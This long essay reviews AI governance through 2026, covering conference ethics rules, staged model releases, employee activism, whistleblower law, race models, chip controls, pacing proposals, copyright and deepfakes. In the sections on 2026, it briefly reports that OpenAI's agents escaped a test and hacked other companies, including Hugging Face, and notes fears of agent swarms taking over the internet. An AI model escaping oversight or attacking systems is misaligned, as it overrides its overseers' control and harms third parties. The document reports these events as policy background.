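Academic conferences can sanction researchers, whose careers depend on publishing. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10 per cent of all papers, and 25 per cent of theoretical ones, in effect had no statement, and some of these said only "Not applicable". Authors used words for "positive" more often than words for "negative". The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT.

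The organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist after a year, partly because authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Ashurst and colleagues thought authors had an incentive to play down harms and little reason to think hard about them.

Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. The organisers sent 13 papers with good technical reviews to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, 2021). These penalties affected very few of the more than 9,000 submissions.

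What happens after a rejection is less encouraging. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, followed papers that reviewers had flagged at ICLR, a conference that publishes its reviews even of rejected work. Of 1,857 flagged papers that failed or that their authors withdrew, they could trace 446 to a later version:

| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers |
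|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 |
| Mainly the wording | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

Eighty-three per cent left the research unchanged. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions once the paper was rejected. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview compared peer review to a "coin flip".

These figures don't show that 83 per cent of authors behaved badly. In most of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read closely, only one reviewer had raised the concern, and that reviewer may have been wrong. The study also leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, but some of the 76 may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons.

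NeurIPS (2026) now has a code of ethics whose penalties include withdrawing a paper and informing the author's employer. The conference refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. These rules don't affect a company that never submits its work to a conference, and the leading developers no longer publish how they build their best models.

### Holding back GPT-2

OpenAI tried another kind of restraint in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one maliciously, for example to spread disinformation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

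Two graduate students had already released a copy of similar size in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. A developer acting alone can delay a release only until others catch up. The experiment still set a precedent for keeping a trained model private while publishing a paper about it. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, which let it cut off abusers and charge customers.

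Researchers were fairly sympathetic to such caution. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues wrote in autumn 2019 to 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 answered at least some questions. While 84 per cent thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22 per cent thought they must always share the trained model. Fifty-nine per cent agreed that institutions should discuss possible harms seriously before publishing, and 68 per cent wanted AI safety to have a higher priority.

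AI researchers trusted armed forces far less than the public did. On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers working in the United States rated the American military's trustworthiness in developing AI at 0.73, while the American public rated it at 1.56. Fifty-eight per cent of researchers strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their employer took up work on lethal autonomous weapons.

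With a response rate of 17 per cent, the results may be biased, and researchers can threaten to resign in a questionnaire without having to do it. But the view on safety has held up in a larger sample. When Katja Grace's AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, about 70 per cent wanted safety research to be given higher priority.

### Pressure from employees

Computer scientists had more influence as employees whom companies found hard to replace than as advisers, their role in the agenda's examples. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About a dozen resigned. In June Google decided not to renew its contract, and it then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. In the 2019 survey, 59 per cent of researchers supported Google's withdrawal and 9 per cent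 opposed it.

The protest changed what Google did but did not stop Project Maven. Other contractors took over the work, and eight years later Maven was helping to select targets in Iran. Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025.

Employees have since had less success with similar demands. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter in early 2026 urging their companies to resist the Pentagon's pressure to loosen limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI still made its agreement with the Pentagon.

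Employees also pushed for the right to speak publicly. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI soon released most of them from the promise. In June thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, published a letter calling for a "right to warn" the public. They said AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

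Their best argument was that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while developing a dangerous model was usually legal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly closes this gap. For example, a safety tester who believes that a new model could help someone make a deadly virus can now tell the state's attorney general if her managers plan to release it anyway. The company may not punish her for reporting it, even if the release is lawful. Large developers must also let such staff report dangers anonymously within the company.

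The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer on another team who notices the same danger may have only the older laws to rely on. The danger must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law does not protect the tester if she goes to a newspaper.

The EU's general whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, are broader in some ways. They protect contractors as well as employees, and sometimes people who go public, but only for reporting a breach of the law. A US federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would cover reports of dangers as well as breaches, but it was still a proposal at the start of 2026.

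Another letter followed on 28 July 2026. In "Pacing the Frontier", employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324.

The Google petition was a revolt against management, but Dario Amodei signed this letter, and OpenAI endorsed its aim in a company statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter made it easier for company heads to discuss a slowdown in public, but it probably wasn't the only reason they did so. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked other companies. Sam Altman said the breach had affected him "viscerally", according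 to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By early December, the letter had not led to any law.

### Whether codes delayed the law

Critics say that ethics codes did harm by giving companies a substitute for regulation. By 2019 at least 84 groups had published principles for AI. Mittelstadt argued that developers give up nothing by signing such a code, and that signing improves their reputation and gives politicians a reason not to legislate. Google's pledge on weapons fits this criticism, since the company could withdraw it at any time.

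Defenders reply that the codes worked out terms that lawmakers later used. A good test is to compare a later statute with the voluntary ethics guidelines that the European Commission's expert group on AI published in April 2019. The group had 52 members from companies, universities and campaign groups. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had worked on a list of uses of AI that Europe should never allow, called "red lines". He wrote that industry representatives had insisted on removing that phrase, and he called the result "ethics washing". The final guidelines listed some of these uses as "critical concerns".

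| Subject in the 2019 guidelines | Treatment in the 2024 EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human oversight | A duty to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them |
| AI that people mistake for a human | A duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| Scoring of citizens | A ban on social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Autonomous weapons | None, because the Act exempts military systems |

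The Act's preamble cites the guidelines, so the defenders are right about the terms. The guidelines also didn't stop Europe from legislating, since the Commission proposed the Act only two years later. But they influenced the Act because politicians had separately decided to pass a law. Ursula von der Leyen promised one in July 2019, while seeking the Commission's presidency.

The critics are right about the delay. The ban on social scoring took effect in February 2025, but the duty to provide human oversight of high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, more than eight years after the guidelines appeared. Until then, a company can ignore the guidelines on human oversight without breaking the Act.

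## How governments and rival developers would respond to advanced AI

A voluntary code cannot determine what governments will do about AI, or what a careful developer's rivals will do in the meantime. Russell and colleagues wrote little about either subject in the 2015 agenda. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* covers both near the end, under forecasting and policy. It includes questions about bans, nationalisation and secrecy, and about what happens when one country restricts a technology in which others invest heavily. It also includes questions about whether rules should apply to software, hardware, projects or individuals, how the world's computing power is distributed, and when countries would cooperate on safety.

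People who asked early questions about how governments and rival developers would respond to advanced AI meant AI that could match or surpass people at most things. By 2026, politicians and company heads were arguing about nearly all of these questions.

### A model of the race

The compilers noted an argument that several competing projects are more likely to cause an accident than a single one, because nobody wants to lose. They took it from a short technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. The model has these variables:

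- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety precautions *s*. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is how much worse it is for a team if a rival succeeds instead. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When μ, which sets the spread of capabilities, is large, cutting corners gains a team little.

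Suppose two bitter rivals, with μ and *e* both equal to 1, don't know how capable either of them is, and both choose a safety level of 0.60. If one drops to 0.59, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.6 to it, so its expected payoff rises by 0.006. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep cutting safety until they reach 0.5, where the two are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent. In general, when no team knows how capable any of them is, each chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

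If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, weaker teams take more risk. In the same example, a team does best by setting its safety level at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.1.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival, with *e* at 1, chooses 0.3, because at any higher level the rival could overtake it by abandoning precautions. With *e* at 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, because the rival would no longer gain by overtaking it.

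These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give when μ is 1:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every row. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information raises it too, since teams that know nothing can't tell whether they are behind and so have no reason to gamble on catching up. Extra teams can make the race safer in one case, when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. With μ at 4 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

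The practical advice was to merge projects, share discoveries and build trust. But the model assumes that one winner takes everything, that all teams dislike one another equally, and that precautions only slow a team down. A company that sells AI to banks may lose customers if its product is unsafe. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield pointed out that customers, courts and regulators can give companies reasons to be careful, but doubted these would be enough. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned a year earlier that describing AI as a race could itself persuade governments to cut corners on safety.

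The idea of a single winner is also disputed. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what a lead in AI consists of, on which abilities and for how long, and why a slightly better AI system should outweigh factories, energy and alliances. No developer's lead has ended the competition so far. The race model is more useful for judging how much time a leading developer has for caution. Companies publish test scores and can try one another's products, so they are closest to the case in which capability is public, and a developer with a lead of a few months has only those months to spend on caution.

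### Open research and open-weight models

If small leads are dangerous, publishing research may be too, because it helps rivals catch up. Bostrom works through the consequences in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper he first circulated in 2016. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists it among the main products of the 2015 grant for a policy centre, although the funding note in the journal version names only the European Research Council.

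Bostrom expected openness to bring short-term economic benefits. He thought that in the long run it would leave developers much closer together, with the remaining differences coming mainly from computing power and data. If a developer needed six months to make a finished system safe, it would lose its lead in a close race by stopping, and in a large field somebody would probably carry on without the safeguards. A safe system that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one would be just as hard to justify.

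The nearest thing to a test of Bostrom's predictions is the open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter because its developer publishes the parameters. Meta released several from 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek startled investors with another in January 2025. The best ones are now Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. Bostrom was right that many more groups would work near the frontier and that access to chips would matter more. But openness is only one cause of the close race. The leading American companies keep their methods secret and are still "rarely more than a few months apart", as Dario Amodei wrote in an essay described in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

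That is also a partial answer to the survey's question about secrecy, which has bought these companies months rather than years.

Bostrom hoped that outsiders would improve safety if they could examine the most advanced systems, and academics do use open-weight models for much of their safety research. But outsiders can also remove a model's safeguards, as researchers did with one of Meta's models in 2023 for less than $200. Bostrom was concerned mainly with published code and ideas, and did not discuss this problem. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports large differences in how carefully developers prepare open-weight releases, and no common standard for deciding when one is safe.

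He also saw that a project could start open and close later, but that nobody could then rely on its openness as a promise to share the benefits. OpenAI, founded in December 2015, started open and later became closed.

There is also a serious case for openness. Yann LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist, has said in a remark quoted by Georgetown University's CSET that a few companies controlling what people read and learn is more dangerous than the misuse of open models. Bostrom accepted that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise AI, but he thought it mattered more that openness would leave less time for safety work. The events of 2026 give that concern some support.

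### Chips and computing thresholds

On the survey's question of what to regulate, governments have mostly chosen hardware, or have used computing power to decide which models and companies need rules.

| Measure | Target | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, from October 2022 | Hardware | A licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, from August 2025 | Models, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Documentation and a copyright policy for most; risk assessment, incident reports and security for the largest |
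| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Public reports on new models, reports of serious incidents and, for companies with revenue over $500 million, a published safety plan |
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Foreign users of two models | An end to their access |

The survey's question about where the world's computing power was located turned out to matter. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that about 75 per cent of the capacity of the AI supercomputers in its sample was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Companies owned about 80 per cent of the sample's capacity, up from 40 per cent in 2019. Chips are also easier to count than algorithms, and very few firms can make the best chips.

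But the American controls have been incomplete and inconsistent. Nvidia designed chips that fell just inside the 2022 limits, and officials tightened the limits a year later. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of one such chip, the H20. That summer it allowed them again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December it agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200 for 25 per cent.

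Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If so, hardware controls can slow a rival, though they also give China a reason to build its own chips. In early December, Congress was considering stricter controls.

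The thresholds in the table are numbers of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each training token. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 3.6 × 10²⁵. Its developer would have the extra duties in Europe but would fall outside SB 53.

A threshold based on training compute spares small companies, and a developer can calculate before training whether the rules will apply. But it is a rough guide to danger, because a small model that has learned from a larger one's answers, or that spends longer on each problem, can be very capable without coming near the limit. President Biden used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in an October 2023 order that made developers report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day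 back in office.

### Calo's commission and the safety institutes

Russell and colleagues also asked how governments could get the expertise they needed, and cited Calo's *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014). Calo suggested a small American agency of engineers and lawyers that would advise other bodies, such as the aviation regulator on drones or the courts on driverless cars, but would not issue rules of its own.

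Congress never created the commission Calo proposed. The closest equivalents are the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023, which several other countries then copied. Their staff test models, sometimes before release, and advise ministers and officials. They study language models far more than robots, which were Calo's subject. Like his commission, they cannot forbid anything, and developers cooperate mostly by agreement. Both governments removed the word "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025.

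By June 2026 Amodei thought advice and publicity were not enough. He proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can keep an unsafe aircraft on the ground. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted compulsory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates its own development. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing a lenient one.

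### Bans and takeovers

The same month, the US government showed that it could block models without any such agency. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the Commerce Department, citing undefined national security concerns, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by suspending both models entirely for several weeks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials thought it had similar abilities.

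This came close to the ban asked about in the survey, but it was temporary, and the government used export law rather than a law on AI. It also bears out Bostrom's prediction that openness about what a system can do would make government control easier, since officials would know when to step in, while openness about the technology would make control harder. The Commerce Department could stop Anthropic from serving its models, but it could not have recalled an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

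No government has nationalised a leading developer. The United States came closest in February 2026, when the Pentagon, in a dispute over military use of Claude, threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry. Proposals for public stakes in AI companies would make the government a part-owner but would not necessarily give it control. So far the United States has chosen to use contracts, licences and threats rather than take ownership, which leaves the companies paying for the data centres.

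### The pacing proposals of 2026

The race model implies that a leader who slows down alone may only let someone less careful take the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps to avoid this. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, so that others could check its promises. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Third, the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

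Amodei's two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thinks the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in March 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

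Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the proposal within a day, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had come out against slowing down two days earlier. A slowdown would hold back all the companies that build models together, but it would reduce a chip company's sales.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,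 Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserted, without arguing for it, that careful developers can make the risks very small.

Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. OpenAI had already paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Kahn (2026).

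These delays are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of both the race model and Bostrom's paper, since two leading companies did stop for a while. They also show how little one company can achieve by pausing. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. That estimate is plausible, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments and other developers are continuing their work.

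A meaningful slowdown would need China's participation. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's earlier idea of a pause was conditional on laboratories in several countries stopping together and on a way to check that they had. Checking compliance is as hard for AI development as it is for autonomous weapons. The US and Chinese governments have agreed on something much smaller, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, after a Chinese state visit to Washington in September.

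### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plans in August as a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In December Axios reported that he called the November version regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that was winning and about to sell shares to the public.

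Whether AI safety regulation unfairly favors large developers depends on the rule. Suppose tests, audits and reports cost every developer $20 million a year. That is about 0.03% of revenue for a company that takes in $60 billion, but half the revenue of one that takes in $40 million. A law that applied to both would protect the large company, which is why supporters of open models are suspicious of licensing. A computing threshold high enough to exempt the small company removes most of that advantage.

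A compulsory wait before using a new model hurts the leading company most, because it has the most useful model. But limiting every company's speed would tend to preserve their current order, and Anthropic is at or near the front. Anthropic also wants Congress to let states pass stricter laws in most areas, which would be odd if it were seeking a single lenient regulator. Its motives may well be mixed, but having officials rather than companies set the tests and choose the evaluators would address critics' concerns better than rejecting the plan.

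### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

One question in the survey was what would make the public take AI safety seriously. In the November 2026 congressional elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale. Rival groups also spent heavily. Investors and an OpenAI founder had put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, which opposes strict state laws, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours regulation.

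Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI as an issue had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's groups had done badly and those favouring safety rules had done well. It said strong legislation was now much more likely, though any bill would still need President Trump's signature. AI had become an election issue, but safety in the compilers' sense was only a small part of it.

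### From an Oxford grant to government

The largest of the 2015 grants, to Bostrom's joint Oxford and Cambridge centre, was meant to prepare for this period. The call for proposals had invited new centres on policy and forecasting, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant*. Bostrom's centre proposed to develop and test policies before the technology existed. He promised in the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* that it would be the largest group of its kind in the world.

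The centre's early researchers discussed whether countries could build advanced AI together, as they had built the International Space Station, and one drafted a paper on the importance of warning shots. The centre's main research programme became the Governance of AI Program, or GovAI. Kumar reports that in about 2018 one of its researchers, Jade Leung, conceded that GovAI had no policy recommendations robust enough for governments to adopt in the near term.

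People from the programme later had considerable influence. Leung became chief technology officer of Britain's AI safety institute and then the prime minister's adviser on AI. Allan Dafoe, who directed GovAI with Bostrom, went to Google DeepMind. Markus Anderljung of GovAI led *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which proposed risk assessments before release and outside scrutiny of the most capable models. He then helped chair the drafting of the EU's code of practice, which describes how developers can meet their duties for general-purpose models.

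The research is even connected to the chip controls through the people involved. Carrick Flynn, who helped Dafoe set up his research group at Oxford, wrote a 2020 paper with Saif Khan on keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. Khan later worked on technology policy at the White House. This connection does not prove that the research caused the policy. American officials had been restricting sales to the Chinese company Huawei since 2019, for reasons unrelated to the Oxford group.

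Many people would say that ChatGPT did more to prompt governments to act than all of this research combined, and the timing largely supports this view. In the year after its release on 30 November 2022, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety and founded its AI Safety Institute, Biden signed his executive order on AI, and the European Parliament added much tougher rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act. Researchers had been making similar arguments for years to much smaller audiences.

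Two important policies took shape before ChatGPT could have influenced them. The United States announced its chip controls seven weeks before ChatGPT's release. Six days after the release, EU governments agreed that the AI Act should cover general-purpose AI, which was too soon for ChatGPT to have been the reason. The Future of Life Institute had been lobbying for this since 2021. After ChatGPT, ministers suddenly wanted AI policies and needed people who had already thought about them, but there were not many outside the AI companies. The early research probably affected what ministers did more than when they did it. Its influence is easiest to see in Britain, where a former GovAI researcher advises the prime minister.

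## Disputes that the agendas did not foresee

A fair test of the early lists also has to start with the disputes of 2026 and check whether the documents of 2014 and 2015 covered them. Anyone who picked the disputes by hand could make those documents look as good or bad as they liked. Law firms have less reason to skew the selection, because they list disputes to warn clients what legislators will ask them about.

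In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), published two weeks after the November elections, WilmerHale expects Congress to investigate chip exports, military AI, cyberattacks, model testing, bias and Chinese open-weight models, as well as the campaign issues of jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Morgan Lewis' *US Congressional Investigations Ahead of the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) lists intellectual property, privacy, automated decisions and government purchasing. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* covers state bills on subjects including sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people), AI companions, pricing, elections and health care.

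The table merges the overlapping subjects and compares them with the 2015 agenda, Horvitz's 18 topics and *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*.

| Dispute in 2026 | Closest early question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | When, and in what order, machines will take over jobs (Russell and colleagues) | Asked |
| Military AI | Whether autonomous weapons can obey the laws of war (Russell and colleagues) | Asked |
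| Cyberattacks using AI | What malicious software criminals might build (Horvitz) | Asked |
| Privacy, surveillance and policing | How privacy rights apply when machines read surveillance data (Russell and colleagues) | Asked |
| Chatbots that pass for people | Whether automated telephone voices should identify themselves (Horvitz) | Asked |
| AI companions and children's use of chatbots | People's relationships with software and dependence on it (Horvitz) | Partly asked |
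| Elections | Software that secretly persuades people to vote differently (Horvitz) | Partly asked |
| Health care | Automated decisions where the stakes are high (Horvitz) | Partly asked |
| Biased decisions and outputs | Income gaps along lines of race, class and gender (Russell and colleagues) | Partly asked |
| Personalised prices | Consumer markets that AI could disrupt (Russell and colleagues) | Partly asked |
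| Testing models before release | How engineers can verify a system's behaviour (Russell and colleagues) | Partly asked |
| Chip exports | Whether to regulate hardware, and where computing power is (longer survey) | Partly asked |
| Copyright | None | Not asked |
| Sexual deepfakes | None | Not asked |
| Data centres and electricity bills | None | Not asked |
| Chinese open-weight models | None | Not asked |
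| Government purchasing of AI | None | Not asked |

Together, the questions in the three documents cover five of the 17 disputes, partly cover seven and miss five. Those in the 2015 agenda alone cover four, partly cover three and miss ten.

Another reader might merge the rows differently, and a European list would differ. American politics also affects what gets on the list. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) points out that President Trump's December 2025 order, which aimed to override many state AI laws, made exceptions for child safety and data centres. States then legislated heavily on both, though they would probably have done much of this anyway.

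### Copyright in training data

To train a model on a book, a developer has to copy it. American law permits some copying without permission as fair use. Judges weigh four things: the purpose of the use, the kind of work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. In AI cases they have argued mostly about purpose and market effect. A "transformative" use, one that serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original, counts in the copier's favour.

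Two federal judges in California ruled in the same week of June 2025 on whether training AI models on copyrighted books is fair use. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training was fair use because it was highly transformative, and he allowed the company to scan books it had bought. But he ruled that downloading more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library was not fair use. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors who sued had produced too little evidence of harm to their sales. He added that in many cases such training would be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing books.

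Suppose a model learns from a guide to growing roses and never repeats a sentence of it. People then use the model to publish a hundred new rose guides, and sales of the original halve. Chhabria would count that loss against the developer, but Alsup would not, because the new guides copy nothing that copyright protects. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching children to write well creates competition for writers.

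The piracy claims still exposed Anthropic to large damages. The law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest sums for deliberate infringement. For the roughly 482,000 books in the case, that is between $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 a book, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The money was for the pirated copies, and under Alsup's ruling a developer that buys and scans a book owes its author nothing more.

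The first appeal ruling on training AI with copyrighted work went against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up founded in 2014, wanted to build a legal search tool, but Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, refused it a licence. ROSS then trained its tool on about 25,000 question-and-answer memos that a contractor had based largely on Westlaw's case summaries. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit court of appeals ruled that this was not fair use. The ruling does not settle the question for generative AI, because ROSS competed directly with Westlaw and the court distinguished its tool from generative AI. Suits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance.

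### Synthetic images and voices

A "nudification" app turns an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. By 2015 researchers already had one technique for generating fake images, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had described in June 2014. It trains two neural networks together. One generates images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. The first faces produced this way were tiny and blurred. By the end of 2017 a Reddit user was using a different kind of neural network to put actresses' faces into pornographic videos.

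When the company Deeptrace counted the deepfake videos online in 2019, it found 14,678, and 96 per cent were pornography made without the subject's consent, although much of the early public alarm had been about faked politicians. The tools later became part of mainstream products. Around New Year 2026, users of X used its chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

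The European Union responded by adding a ban on nudification apps to the AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission, and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In the United States, a May 2025 law makes it a crime to publish such fakes and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate has also passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue, according to JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*.

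Political fakes are a real but so far smaller problem. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the primary. Before the 2026 midterms, researchers tested the safeguards of leading chatbots, and several of the chatbots produced realistic photographs of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026). The test is good evidence that the safeguards are weak, but it can't show whether such pictures change anyone's vote.

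### Emotional reliance on chatbots

The lawsuits over teenagers' suicides concern the worst outcomes. Many more people simply become attached to a chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

The best controlled study so far is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang, Auren Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks and randomly assigned them to nine groups. A third typed, a third talked to a version of ChatGPT with a neutral voice, and a third talked to one with a more expressive voice. Within each third, some discussed personal matters, some discussed set impersonal topics, and some talked about whatever they liked.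 The participants sent more than 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day.

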